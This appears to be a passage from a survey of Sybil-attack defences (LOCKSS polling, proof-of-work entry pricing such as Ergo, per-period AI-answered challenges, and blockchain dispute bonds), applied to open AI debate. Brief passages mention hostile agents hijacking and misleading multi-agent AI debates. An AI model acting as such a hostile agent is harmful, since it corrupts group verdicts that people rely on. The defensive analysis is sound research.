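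*First-hand reputation* decides whose requests get priority. Each peer grades every other peer it has dealt with, separately for each volume. A peer that has supplied more votes than it has received is in credit, one that has supplied fewer is in debt, and the rest are even. Misbehaviour puts a peer straight into debt, and all grades drift towards debt over time. An attacker therefore can't behave well for years and then use the accumulated credit for one large attack, as the delayed attackers in the MiniRep tests tried to do.

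Requests from peers in credit or even standing skip the next filter, *random dropping*. In the simulations, peers discarded 80% of requests from debtors and 90% of those from strangers. The rate is higher for strangers so that a debtor gains nothing by changing its name. Once a peer admits one request from either group, it rejects all others from both groups for a day. Giuli and colleagues call this the refractory period, and it applies to each volume separately.

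This cap works without identity checks because it covers all strangers and debtors together, so a thousand new identities would compete for the same daily place. In a 90-day polling round, a peer lets in at most 90 requests from strangers and debtors, plus about 30 from peers in good standing, for a total of about four times the normal number.

*Introductions* give honest newcomers another way in. When a peer votes, it can introduce others it considers loyal, and each of those can skip the random drops and the waiting period once. Using one introduction cancels the introducer's others for that volume, so they don't pile up. Maniatis, Baker and colleagues (2004) note that an attacker could exploit this only by keeping some identities in good standing to make introductions and sacrificing others to use them. The introducers would have to earn their good standing by voting, and honest peers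 ask for votes only at their fixed pace.

### Making a request cost what it imposes

The last defence is *effort balancing*, which requires anyone making a request to do at least as much work as the request creates for the receiver. It adapts Dwork and Naor's idea of computational postage, but bases the required work on the receiver's effort, which is easier to measure than a spammer's earnings.

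LOCKSS uses *memory-bound puzzles*, which make the solver's computer spend most of its time fetching data from memory. Computers differ less in memory speed than in processor speed, so an attacker with expensive machines gains a smaller advantage over a library with a cheap one.

One payment at the start wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can stop partway through a poll. Giuli and colleagues distinguish three ways to exploit this:

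- In a *desertion attack*, the attacker leaves after causing more work than it has done. It might request an expensive vote cheaply, or answer a request with garbage. The requester's puzzles must therefore cover the full cost of the vote, and the voter must include a proof that covers the cost of hashing one block, which is all it takes to expose a garbage vote.
- In a *reservation attack*, the attacker gets a voter to set aside time and then never goes ahead. An entry puzzle, sent with the first message, covers the time the voter loses by waiting.
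- In a *wasteful attack*, the attacker obtains a vote and throws it away to save the effort of checking it. The requester must therefore return a receipt, a string of 160 bits that its computer produces only by doing the checking.

The size of the entry puzzle depends on how often peers drop requests. Giuli and colleagues set it at 20% of the total puzzle effort for a complete exchange. If that total is 100 seconds, the requester spends 20 seconds on each attempt and loses them if the voter drops the request. The table leaves out rejections during the refractory period.

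| Requester's standing | Chance of admission per attempt | Average attempts | Effort before admission | Effort for the whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or even | 100% | 1 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Debt | 20% | 5 | 100 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Stranger | 10% | 10 | 200 seconds | 280 seconds |

An attacker in debt is admitted once in five attempts, so it spends 5 × 20 = 100 seconds on average before a voter considers its request. A peer in good standing spends the same amount of time on a complete exchange, so an attacker that quits early saves nothing compared with behaving well from the start. But an honest stranger spends almost three times as long as an established peer to get the same vote.

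### An attacker with unlimited computing power

Giuli and colleagues tested the whole set of defences by simulating 100 loyal peers over two years. The attacker had unlimited addresses and computing power, and it could see when each victim was free. All its addresses began in debt, which gave it twice a stranger's chance of admission. It then sent requests continuously and followed one of three strategies. Each cell below gives the figure for peers with 50 volumes, then the figure for peers with 600. The effort and time columns show multiples of the level without an attack.

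| Attacker's strategy | Loyal peers' effort per successful poll | Cost ratio | Time between successful polls | Damaged copies per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 / 1 | none | 1 / 1 | 4.8 / 5.2 |
| Quit after the entry puzzle | 1.40 / 1.31 | 1.93 / 2.04 | 1.11 / 1.10 | 5.0 / 6.4 |
| Quit without returning a receipt | 2.61 / 2.50 | 1.55 / 1.60 | 1.11 / 1.10 | 5.9 / 6.2 |
| Take part fully | 2.60 / 2.49 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.11 / 1.10 | 5.6 / 6.2 |

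The attacker got the most for its effort by following the protocol to the end. This raised the loyal peers' effort to about two and a half times the normal level, at a cost ratio just above one. The ratio was lower than for quitting before the receipt, which is odd because finishing should take the attacker more work. Giuli and colleagues don't explain this. The differences in damage between the strategies are small, and with only three runs per setting they may be due to chance.

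Many attackers could afford this attack, even though its cost ratio was near one. With 600 volumes, it raised the average load on each peer from 9% to 21%. The 100 peers together were then doing the work of about 21 fully occupied machines, so the attacker would have needed about 22 cheap computers. The attack's small effect should discourage attackers more than its cost, since it would leave only one more copy in every 10,000 damaged and make the wait between polls 10% longer.

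### Rate limits compared with prices

Giuli and colleagues credit the rate limits with containing an attacker who doesn't care how much effort the attack takes, because the limits stop the attacker from turning extra computing power into extra requests. A rough calculation supports this. For each volume, a peer normally holds one poll of its own per round and votes in about 30 held by others. Effort balancing suggests that holding the poll takes about as much work as casting those 30 votes, so each job can be counted as one unit. If the attacker fills every daily place, the peer votes 90 more times, which adds three units. Its total effort rises from two units to five, or 2.5 times the normal level, which almost exactly matches the simulation.

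They also varied the length of the refractory period while keeping the attacker's strategy the same. With the standard 24 hours, peers with 50 volumes had an average load of 2% under attack. With a period of one hour, the load rose to 21%. At that rate, a library with 600 volumes would have needed two and a half computers working full time just to answer requests. The attacker still had to spend computing effort on every request, but it had enough computing power to do so, and the requirement didn't prevent the overload.

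Prices have another disadvantage against large attackers. *Economies of Scale in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2014) argues that participants who contribute more resources to peer-to-peer networks pay less per unit and get efficient new hardware first. The same should apply to an attacker buying machines to solve puzzles. A daily cap limits everyone equally, whatever they pay for computing.

Giuli and colleagues kept the puzzles anyway. Real attackers have limited resources, so requiring more computation for each attack should make attacks less frequent. The puzzles also make the lower-effort forms of desertion unattractive, whereas a cap alone would let an attacker fill the daily place with almost no effort.

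Combining computational puzzles with a rate limit doesn't always protect honest users. *PoW bucket bloom* describes Keysafe, a small storage server that uses both. If an attacker uses a lot of computing power to try to fill its disk, the server can slow down until filling the disk would take a very long time. But its developer concedes that the same attacker could send so many requests that legitimate users would have to solve difficult puzzles and would then time out while waiting. LOCKSS avoids much of this problem because peers in good standing don't compete with strangers for places.

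Readers in LOCKSS use only their own library's copy, so nobody is waiting for a poll to finish, and the designers can predict how many requests honest peers will make. A debate with a deadline couldn't spread its work over three months, and a cap on requests set for a quiet week might shut out honest participants during a busy one.

An attacker can avoid both puzzles and request limits by flooding the peers' network connections until they can't communicate. In the simulation, repeated six-month blackouts of every peer raised the number of damaged copies to 35 per 10,000, nearly seven times the normal level. The main protection is the large number of copies, because peers can repair theirs from others if the attacker cuts off only some of them or lets them reconnect.

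### The burden on newcomers

Because strangers and debtors share one daily place at each peer, an attacker can easily keep honest strangers out. Giuli and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent worthless requests from new addresses without doing the required computation. Peers dropped most of these requests at random, but a peer that let one in stopped accepting strangers and debtors for a day. When the attacker did this to every peer for two years, honest strangers and debtors could no longer get in without an introduction. They kept solving entry puzzles for requests that other peers then rejected. The average effort per successful poll rose by 33%, and almost all of the increase fell on the defenders.

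The archive itself was hardly affected. The rate of damaged copies rose only from 5.2 to 5.9 per 10,000, and the average load from 9% to 11%. Established peers could still collect votes from one another, and any ten good votes were enough.

Introductions made little difference to these costs. They mainly kept the choice of voters unpredictable. Without them, peers under a long attack relied almost entirely on a list of friends chosen by their operators, and an attacker who can guess the voters knows which machines to target. A longer refractory period also makes voters easier to guess, because it leaves fewer places for strangers. Giuli and colleagues chose 24 hours because longer periods reduced the defenders' costs only slightly.

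The simulation probably understates the burden on newcomers because the same 100 loyal peers were present throughout. Giuli and colleagues postponed studying what happens when new libraries keep joining, so their results don't show how long a new library without an introduction would wait, or how many would give up.

This burden would matter more in a debate. A LOCKSS peer loses little when it drops an honest stranger, because other peers hold the same journal, but a judge who drops the only participant to have found a flaw may reach the wrong verdict. A stranger's request to a LOCKSS peer has a one in ten chance of surviving the random drops, the same chance that the decisive line of code had when a judge read 40 of 401 contributions. Introductions from established participants could help newcomers, but someone who finds a flaw that everybody else has missed may not know anyone in the debate.

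### A network that checks certificates

Libraries can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance who may join. CLOCKSS, a closed network that uses the same software, reported that it had 12 machines and that both ends of every connection checked each other's security certificates. Its operators therefore considered the defences against Sybil attacks unnecessary and left them out. Each machine held a poll on each volume about every 100 days, so one or another of its 12 copies was checked roughly every eight days.

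*Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues, 2015) describes CLOCKSS and the open Global LOCKSS Network, which had nearly 150 independently run peers. By then the developers were trying to reduce the resources that polls used. Hashing used the most, so they added a kind of poll in which a peer hashes only a sample of the files, enough to show that it holds the volume. The paper's account of polling doesn't mention puzzles or report any attacks that would test them, so the case for effort balancing in LOCKSS still depends on the simulations.

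Much like the operators of CLOCKSS, a developer who supplies every agent in a debate can control admission without charging anyone. But certificates would not have stopped the attacks in MADBench, where the attacker took over agents already in the group.

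## Sybil defences that make every identity spend

CLOCKSS could leave out its Sybil defences because its operators decide who may join. A debate open to anyone lacks that control, and Douceur's 2002 paper explains why participants can't easily vet each other.

### Why vouching fails

Douceur showed that an attacker can pass a resource test several times if it has more resources than the weakest honest participant, and without limit if the tests happen at different times. Douceur also found that the alternative of accepting newcomers when existing participants vouch for them fails in similar ways.

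Suppose each participant accepts any identity with 20 vouchers. Once an attacker has 20 accepted identities, it can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with one ordinary computer can instead present one identity to 20 of them, another to the next 20, and so on, until it has 50 identities with enough vouchers each.

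Douceur concludes that a network without a trusted authority can prevent this only if participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He also warns that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

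### Paying when nobody attacks

Resource burning tries to keep an attacker's share of the identities close to its share of some resource, such as computing power, without establishing who is behind each identity. But honest participants have to keep burning the resource even when nobody is attacking, because an attacker could reuse its machines after a one-off test.

Gupta, Saia and Young (2019) argue in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* that this ongoing expense is why few systems other than cryptocurrencies use proof of work. They cite an estimate that Bitcoin used at least 22 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in 2018, enough to power Ireland.

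The computing burden is especially high if members solve puzzles on a fixed schedule, because the schedule has to be strict enough to withstand the largest attack the designers expect. One such defence, REMP, aims to keep hostile identities in the minority. If the attacker controls one eighteenth of the computing power, honest members must always do 17 times as much work as the largest attack would require.

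### An entry price that rises with demand

Gupta, Saia and Young designed a series of defences that cost much less in quiet periods. The most developed is Ergo, which Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe for a network run by a central server. Costs are in units, and the easiest puzzle costs one unit. Ergo has two rules:

1. A newcomer must solve a puzzle that costs one unit plus one for every identity that joined recently. "Recently" means within the time it normally takes for one honest member to join.
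2. When the number of joins and departures since the last check reaches one eleventh of the membership, the server holds a *purge*. Every member must solve a one-unit puzzle at the same time, and the server removes anyone who doesn't answer promptly.

A purge is the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur's argument shows is needed. Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve at most one eighteenth of the puzzles during a purge, so at most 556 of 10,000 members remaining afterward are hostile. If the next 909 newcomers are all hostile, the attacker will control 1,465 of 10,909 identities, or 13%, when the next purge begins. Ergo guarantees that the share stays below one sixth.

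The table shows rough costs for a network with 10,000 honest members, where ten honest members join and ten leave every hour. That is one honest join every six minutes on average, so the entry price depends on how many identities joined in the past six minutes.

| Hostile identities joining per hour | Entry price | Attacker's entry costs per hour | Honest newcomers' entry costs per hour | Honest members' purge costs per hour | Cost ratio |
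|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 220 | none |
| 90 | 11 | 990 | 110 | 1,210 | 0.75 |
| 990 | 101 | 100,000 | 1,010 | 11,110 | about 8 |

Between the last two rows, the total number of identities joining rises tenfold. The attacker pays about a hundred times as much, because it buys about ten times as many identities at about ten times the price. Honest members pay only about nine times as much, because the same number of honest newcomers face the higher price, and purges happen more often but each is no harder than before.

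The entry price balances two costs to honest members. If the price is too high, honest newcomers pay too much. If it is too low, an attacker can cheaply trigger one purge after another. Let *J* be the rate at which honest members join, *A* the rate at which all identities join and *p* the entry price. In a large attack, the attacker spends about *T* = *pA* per hour. Honest newcomers spend *pJ*, and honest members' purge costs are proportional to *A*. Leaving out constant factors, the two honest costs are equal when *p* = *A*/*J*, which is roughly the number of identities that join in the time it takes one honest member to join. The total honest cost is then

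*pJ* + *A* = 2*A* = 2√(*A* × *pJ*) = 2√(*JT*).

Honest members also have costs proportional to *J* when nobody attacks, so the full bound is on the order of

*J* + √(*T*(*J* + 1)).

The formula omits a constant factor. In the table, honest members spend between 11 and 24 times what the formula gives, mostly on purges, so they spend more than the attacker in the smaller attack. They have the advantage only in large attacks, where their spending roughly doubles when the attacker's quadruples.

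An earlier design called CCom always charged one unit for entry, and its honest members could spend on the order of *J* + *T*, which grows in proportion to the attacker's spending. Its successor, GMCom, introduced the square-root bound. Gupta and colleagues also proved that no defence can do fundamentally better if it charges at least a fixed minimum for entry and retests everyone after a fixed fraction of the membership has changed. Some blockchain dispute games have a similar square-root rule for bonds.

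### When many members come and go

The entry price depends on how fast honest members join, but the server can't tell which newcomers are honest. If it underestimates that rate, it counts joins over too long a period and charges ordinary newcomers as if an attack were under way. If it overestimates the rate, attackers get in cheaply and honest members pay for more purges.

Gupta, Saia and Young (2020) point out in *TOGCOM* that GMCom's bound holds only if the system always knows the honest join rate and honest members never join too close together. Popular networks often break the second condition. If 50 honest people join at once under a rule like Ergo's, the first spends one unit, the second two, and so on up to 50, for a total of 1,275 units even though nobody is attacking.

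Ergo estimates the join rate by comparing an old membership list with the current one. When the differences between them amount to five eighths of the current membership, the server divides the current number of members by the time since the old list was saved. An attacker could register and abandon thousands of identities in that time without affecting the comparison, because they would appear on neither list. Hostile identities make up less than a sixth of each list, so they can't account for all of the change.

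This method still assumes some regularity in how honest participants join. Gupta and colleagues divide time into epochs, each lasting until the honest membership has changed by three quarters. The honest join rate may change by a factor of α from one epoch to the next, so it could double in every epoch. Arrivals within an epoch may be uneven by a factor of β.

The allowance for turnover makes the guarantee much weaker. In the main theorem, the bound on honest spending grows by a factor of α⁶β⁴, which is 1,024 if α and β are both 2. The lemma used to prove it contains higher powers, up to α¹¹β¹⁴. In simulations, Ergo's estimates of the join rate were far better than this, ranging from 0.08 to 1.2 times the true rate without an attack and from 0.08 to 4 times during one.

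### Ergo against SybilControl

Gupta and colleagues compared Ergo with several other defences, including SybilControl, in which every identity solves a puzzle to join and then tests its neighbours with new puzzles every half second. They used a week of Bitcoin network records, starting with 9,212 identities, and simulated arrivals and departures for Ethereum and the file-sharing networks BitTorrent and Gnutella. The attacker spent between one and about a million units per second, and each simulation covered 10,000 seconds.

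Once the attacker was spending at least 100 units per second, honest members never spent more under Ergo than under any other defence tested. In the largest attacks, they spent up to about a hundred times less. Gupta and colleagues end SybilControl's curve at the point where it could no longer keep hostile identities below one sixth of the total. The pattern was similar on all four networks.

Adding SybilFuse, a filter that classifies identities by their position in the network, made Ergo's advantage up to ten times larger. The simulation assumed that the filter was right 98% of the time, so an attacker would need about 50 attempts to get each hostile identity in. The filter would also turn away 2% of honest newcomers, but the simulation left out this burden because it counted only the work of solving puzzles.

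These results don't carry over well to small groups. In a debate with 17 honest agents, the one-eighteenth assumption allows the attacker only as much computing power as a single honest agent, so an attacker with two ordinary computers would break the assumption. Ergo also guarantees only that attackers stay in the minority, but in the group debates described earlier, one hostile agent was enough to mislead the others.

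### Resources that attackers can reuse

A purge prevents one machine from answering for two identities at once, but the same machine can answer again at every later purge. In May 2026, Maleki and colleagues proved that reuse of this kind limits what any such defence can achieve. Their result applies when a resource and the rules for using it have four properties:

- The attacker can divide the resource among many identities.
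- A given total brings the same influence however the attacker divides it.
- The resource is still available in the next period.
- The attacker can move it from one identity to another.

As long as coordinating the identities is cheap, the cost of maintaining *s* identities for *T* periods then grows more slowly than *s* × *T*, because the attacker buys the resource only once. No rule change can make the cost proportional to *s* × *T* while all four properties remain. The attacker saves by reusing the resource over time, not by adding identities, since a thousand identities still require a thousand times as much of the resource as one.

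Computing hardware has all four properties because it can work in parallel. An operator can divide a rack of processors among 100 identities today and a different 100 tomorrow.

Removing one of the properties doesn't necessarily help. If a system makes each identity's influence equal to the square root of its contribution, the second property no longer holds. But an attacker with 100 units would have an influence of 10 with one identity and 100 if they divided the units equally among a hundred identities.

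The theorem treats a resource as free to keep once bought, which isn't quite true. If $1,000 in deposits could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the attacker loses $50 a year, and machines wear out. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, September 2026) acknowledges that reusability alone doesn't determine the economic cost, and proposes a resource that identities have to supply again in every period.

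### Fresh answers in every period

Their proposal, the *bounded participation channel*, requires each identity to show that it is active in every period:

1. At the start of the period, a public source publishes an unpredictable random number.
2. The system combines this number with the identity's public key to generate a challenge, such as matching a distorted picture. Nobody can work on the challenge in advance or use one identity's answer for another.
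3. The identity signs its answer and sends it before a short deadline.
4. The system checks the answer and records that the identity took part. It doesn't build up a score, so the identity has to start again in the next period.

A *channel* is whatever answers the challenges, such as one person, one device or one connection to an AI model. If each channel can answer at most τ challenges before the deadline, keeping *s* identities active for *T* periods requires the attacker to use at least

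*sT*/τ

channels, counting a channel once for each period in which it works. The first three steps rely on standard cryptography, but the limit τ is an assumption about the channels.

The system suits AI debate better than a CAPTCHA because it doesn't try to distinguish people from AI. An honest AI agent can easily answer its own challenge, but an operator with a thousand identities must supply a thousand answers in every period.

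Maleki and colleagues measured τ for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None was a leading AI model by September 2026. Each model attempted 100 picture challenges and 100 number sequences.

| Challenge | Deadline | Correct and on time | Average response time | Answers per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted picture | 8 seconds | 97–100% | 2.25–3.57 seconds | 2–3 |
| Continue a number sequence | 12 seconds | 75–78% | 0.95–1.79 seconds | 6–12 |

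At three answers per channel, a thousand identities require 334 channels working at the same time. The limit is less strict if the attacker can rely on the model's faster responses. In a tenth of the trials, GPT-4o responded quickly enough for one channel to answer 22 number sequences.

The cost may still be trivial. An attacker may need little more than a few accounts to open 334 connections to a commercial model. At a tenth of a cent per answer and one answer per period, a thousand identities would cost $50 over 50 periods. A fee per identity per period would also grow with the number of identities and periods, but the organisers could choose its size.

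A more basic problem with the published design is that an attacker could pass its picture challenges without using an AI model. The design generates each challenge from public information by a fixed procedure, and it requires that anyone can check an answer without knowing a secret. With only four pictures to choose from, an attacker's program could check each one and submit the one that passes. The experiment didn't test this attack because it kept the correct answers private. If each message round trip took 50 milliseconds and nothing else slowed the attacker, one channel could answer 160 picture challenges before the deadline.

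Tying each identity to a physical device would avoid the need for difficult challenges. In one version, each identity logs in once a day from its own phone, so a thousand identities require a thousand phones. But an attacker can use the same phones every day, so the purchase cost doesn't grow with time. Maleki and colleagues' bound is on the number of channels, and turning it into a bound on money requires assuming that every channel costs at least some minimum amount in every period. They leave that assumption to be checked for each system, because bulk discounts could make channels cheaper for large attackers.

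### Paying in proportion to the prize

The folk theorem described earlier, from Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, applies to all these schemes. Honest participants must keep spending in proportion to the value they defend, while an attacker can save up for a single attack. This is true even of Ergo, whose honest members spend much less than a large attacker only if the attacker joins quickly. An attacker with enough computing power can instead join slowly, while each entry takes little computation.

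Suppose an attacker adds ten identities an hour to the network in the earlier example, as many as honest members add, and spends about three units on each. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the attacker has 10,000 identities, half of the total, and has spent about 30,000 units adding them. Keeping them through about 23 purges takes roughly another 100,000 units.

If one unit is a second on one processor core, the whole attack costs less than $2 at the rental price in Lee and colleagues' Tor experiments. But by the last purge, the attacker needs about 10,000 cores at once, which the one-eighteenth assumption rules out. Against a patient attacker, the network therefore relies almost entirely on that assumption rather than on the computation required to join.

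To raise the cost of this attack to $10,000, the organisers would have to make each puzzle about 5,700 times harder. Honest members would then spend about $18,000 every six weeks even if nobody attacked, and each purge would take them more than an hour and a half of computing. Members who own idle computers might pay only for electricity, but AI agents that rent their computing would pay the full price.

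A bounded participation channel has the same difficulty. To outvote the honest participants, an attacker needs slightly more identities than they have, and every identity pays the same amount in each period. For a takeover in one period to cost $10,000, the honest participants must together spend almost $10,000 in every period, because they don't know when the attack will come.

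## Bonds in blockchain dispute games

Resource burning makes honest participants use up something valuable even when nobody attacks. A bond only ties up their money for a while, so organisers can set it far higher than a fee. Some blockchains require bonds worth millions of dollars in a procedure that closely resembles AI debate. Two sides disagree about a long computation and narrow their disagreement to a single step, which a referee with very little computing power can check.

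### A small dispute

A *rollup* is a secondary blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply than a main one, usually Ethereum, and reports the results to it. On the rollup Arbitrum One, a participant called a proposer posts a claim about the rollup's new state to Ethereum about once an hour. Ethereum has the list of transactions but doesn't redo the computation, so it allows about a week for anyone to dispute the claim. If nobody does, the claim becomes final, and users can withdraw money from the rollup based on it. A false claim that became final could let an attacker withdraw other people's money.

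*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic dispute between Daria, who defends a claim, and Charlie, who challenges it. Suppose the computation starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The correct result is 256, but Daria claims 264.

1. Daria has to state the value at the halfway point, after step four. She gives 16, and Charlie agrees. The error must be in steps five to eight.
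2. Daria gives 66 as the value after step six. Charlie's own value is 64, so he disputes steps five and six.
3. Daria gives 32 as the value after step five. Charlie agrees, which leaves only step six.
4. The referee doubles 32 and gets 64, so Daria loses.

Three halvings narrow eight steps down to one, and 26 are enough for 67 million. In a real dispute, the two sides post hashes of the rollup's whole state instead of single numbers. Each side also has a clock, like a chess player's, and loses if its time runs out.

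This is recursive debate with two advantages over most debates. Charlie can run the whole computation himself, so he always knows which half contains the error, and Daria can't hide it in an obfuscated argument. The referee also never gets the last step wrong, whereas the judge in an AI debate can. An honest party therefore wins every dispute as long as it can afford to keep replying and its replies reach Ethereum. Attackers have to exhaust its money, block its messages or settle for causing delay.

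### BoLD and its three bonds

Arbitrum's original procedure was vulnerable to delay. Each participant defended its own bond and took part in one dispute at a time. An attacker could put one identity behind a false claim and several behind the correct one, then have those several lose to the first as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that *N* identities could delay withdrawals by about 2*N* challenge periods, or about 20 weeks for ten identities. To prevent this, Arbitrum let only a short list of well-known organisations take part.

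Its replacement, BoLD, went live in February 2025 and is open to anyone. A participant must commit in advance to a hash of every intermediate state as well as the final one. After that, only one reply is possible at each halving, so a saboteur can't post the correct claim and then lose on purpose. If one honest participant drops out, any other can continue from the same position. The honest side needs only one bond for its claim, and an attacker gains nothing by registering more identities behind that claim. Each additional false claim needs its own bond.

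All disputes in BoLD run at the same time, so extra false claims don't make the process longer. The honest claim wins once it has gone about a week without an opposing reply. An attacker who can't block messages to Ethereum adds only a few hours to the normal waiting time, and one who blocks them for a week adds about a week.

A disagreement can cover up to 2^69 steps, and hashing the state after each one would take far too long. The two sides therefore first find the disputed block of transactions, then a range of steps within it, and finally a single step. Arbitrum's *Economics of Disputes in Arbitrum BoLD* gives the bonds in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

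| Action | Bond |
|---|---|
| Posting a claim about the rollup's state | 3,600 ETH |
| Opening the search for a range of steps | 555 ETH |
| Opening the search for a single step | 79 ETH |

The largest bond, 3,600 ETH, is meant mainly to deter delay. In October 2024, Arbitrum One's bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If the owners of that money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, waiting an extra week would have cost them $3.27 million. The bond was worth about $9.2 million at the exchange rate Arbitrum used, nearly three times that loss.

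The smaller bonds protect the honest side from running out of money. Suppose an attacker posts 36,000 ETH to make ten false claims. It can force the honest side to post ten bonds of 555 ETH at the next level, 5,550 ETH in total, and then post nothing more itself. The attacker has committed about 6.5 times as much as the honest side had to add. Arbitrum's published cost ratio is 6.46, which includes transaction fees and assumes that the attack happens when fees are very high.

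Raising this ratio is expensive because each bond has to be a multiple of the one below it. For a ratio of 1,000, a bottom bond of 1 ETH would require bonds of 1,000 ETH at the middle level and a million ETH at the top. Arbitrum also gives a figure of a million ETH, worth $2.56 billion at the time, and rejects such a bond as unreasonable. Its calculation presumably assumes a much smaller bottom bond than the present 79 ETH, which would require 79 million ETH at the top for the same ratio.

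Arbitrum's documentation gives conflicting figures. Its *BoLD FAQ* mentions an example bond of 200 ETH, 1,110 ETH in challenge bonds to resolve a dispute, and a cost ratio of 10, but it also gives bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH when explaining what an attacker would have to pay. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* uses 3,600 ETH to calculate actual payments, and the page on the economics of disputes gives 6.46 as the ratio for BoLD "as deployed". The bonds in the table and the ratio of 6.46 are therefore almost certainly in force, and the other figures look like leftovers from earlier proposals.

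### The square-root rule

With a fixed ratio of 6.46, the money the honest side needs grows in direct proportion to the attacker's budget. Against an attacker with three million ETH, it would need about 460,000 ETH. *Fraud Proof Protocols*, by BoLD co-author Victor Shoup, shows how a single-level version of BoLD could do much better. This version relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly in a form that others can check quickly. The referee can then check a whole block as one step, so the two sides don't have to search inside it.

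Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond for each claim and *P* the honest side's cost of fighting one dispute. The attacker can post at most *T*/*B* false claims. The honest side has to fight each of them and post one bond of its own, so its total outlay is at most

(*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

A small bond lets the attacker start many disputes, while a large one is itself a burden on the honest side. The two terms always multiply to *TP*, whatever the bond, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens when

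*B* = √(*TP*),

and the honest side then needs 2√(*TP*). If the attacker's budget quadruples, the best bond and the honest side's outlay only double. Ergo's entry price led to a similar square root.

Shoup estimates that one dispute costs about 1.3 ETH in transaction fees, almost all of it for 26 halvings. The table applies his formula to an attacker with three million ETH.

| Bond | False claims the attacker can afford | Honest side's cost of disputes | Honest side's total outlay |
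|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ETH | 30,000 | 39,000 ETH | 39,100 ETH |
| 2,000 ETH | 1,500 | 1,950 ETH | 3,950 ETH |
| 20,000 ETH | 150 | 195 ETH | 20,195 ETH |

With the best bond (middle row), the attacker has to spend about 750 times as much as the honest side. Cheaper disputes would raise this ratio. Much of the 1.3 ETH goes to storing a permanent record of each halving on Ethereum, and Shoup estimates that separate one-on-one matches would cost 0.08 ETH each. The best bond would then be about 500 ETH, the honest side would need about 1,000 ETH, and the cost ratio would be about 3,000.

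To choose the best bond, the designers have to guess the attacker's budget. *Escalating bonds* avoid this problem. The first claim requires a bond of *P*, the second 2*P*, the third 3*P* and so on. An attacker who posts *N* false claims pays about *N*²*P*/2 in total. In the worst case, the honest side posts last and needs a bond of about *NP*, plus another *NP* to fight the disputes. An attacker with budget *T* can afford about √(2*T*/*P*) claims, so the honest side needs at most about

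2√(2*TP*).

This is √2 times the outlay with the best fixed bond, or about 41% more. In the example, the attacker could post about 2,150 false claims and the honest side would need about 5,600 ETH, but the honest side's bond in an ordinary week would be 1.3 ETH instead of 2,000. The requirement rises only during an attack, as it does in Ergo and in Tor's puzzle defence, but here honest participants get their bonds back afterwards.

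### Fewer opponents at a time

Another way to protect the honest side is to make the false claims compete with one another. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) proposes a tournament for rollups built with software from Cartesi, where all three authors work. In each round, the protocol sorts the surviving claims into groups of four, and each claim plays a halving dispute against every other claim in its group. The protocol demotes any claim that does not win all its disputes, and eliminates a claim after 21 demotions.

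A participant isn't eliminated after one loss because nothing on Ethereum shows why they failed to reply. They may be dishonest and stalling, or they may be honest and an attacker has blocked their messages. The design assumes that an attacker can block messages for at most a week in total and allows eight hours of slack in every round, so blocking can explain at most about 21 losses.

In Dave, the honest claim never faces more than three opponents at once, however many there are in total. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. Defenders of the honest claim need only one bond of 3 ETH and enough money for transaction fees. Nehab and colleagues compare the designs for an attacker who spends three million ETH, which would cover the bonds for a million false claims in Dave.

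| Design | Honest side's bond | Other outlay | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels, as deployed | 3,600 ETH | about 461,500 ETH | 1 week |

Shoup's estimates for one-level BoLD split the money differently but come to almost the same total. Dave's very large cost advantage comes from the rules of its tournament. Nehab and colleagues point out that false claims would lose even if the bond were zero. The bonds mainly repay the winner's expenses. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) adapts a related tournament to Bitcoin. It reuses the rewards from disputes the honest side has already won, so the money needed at the start stays the same however many challengers appear.

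Dave's weakness is that a few false claims can cause a delay even when the attacker blocks no messages. Shoup examined a faster version with ten-hour rounds, which Nehab and colleagues also describe. A single attacker can make a dispute last 21 rounds, or 8.75 days, which is 1.75 days longer than the normal week. Eight false claims extend it to 12 days. At 3 ETH per claim, those five extra days would cost the attacker only 24 ETH.

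### The price of a delay

A bond that makes theft impossible may still be too small to deter delay. One false claim can cause a delay of at most 42 hours in Dave without blocking. Shoup estimates how much a delay of that length would cost Arbitrum One's users in lost interest at 5% a year.

| Situation | Money delayed | Lost interest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries to withdraw at once | 1 million ETH | about 200 ETH |
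| One very large withdrawal | 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH |
| An ordinary week | 270 ETH per hour | 1.4 ETH |

In an ordinary week, a dispute also delays the claims that follow it. The first of these waits an extra 42 hours, the next 41 hours, and so on, for a total of about 238,000 ETH-hours.

Dave's 3 ETH bond would therefore cover the damage in an ordinary week but only a small fraction of it during a bank run. Shoup initially considered only the bank run. He added the other two estimates after a commenter, Suhyeon, asked about typical conditions, and he concedes that choosing among them is "murky territory". He still favours a bond well above 3 ETH, partly because some costs of delay are hard to measure.

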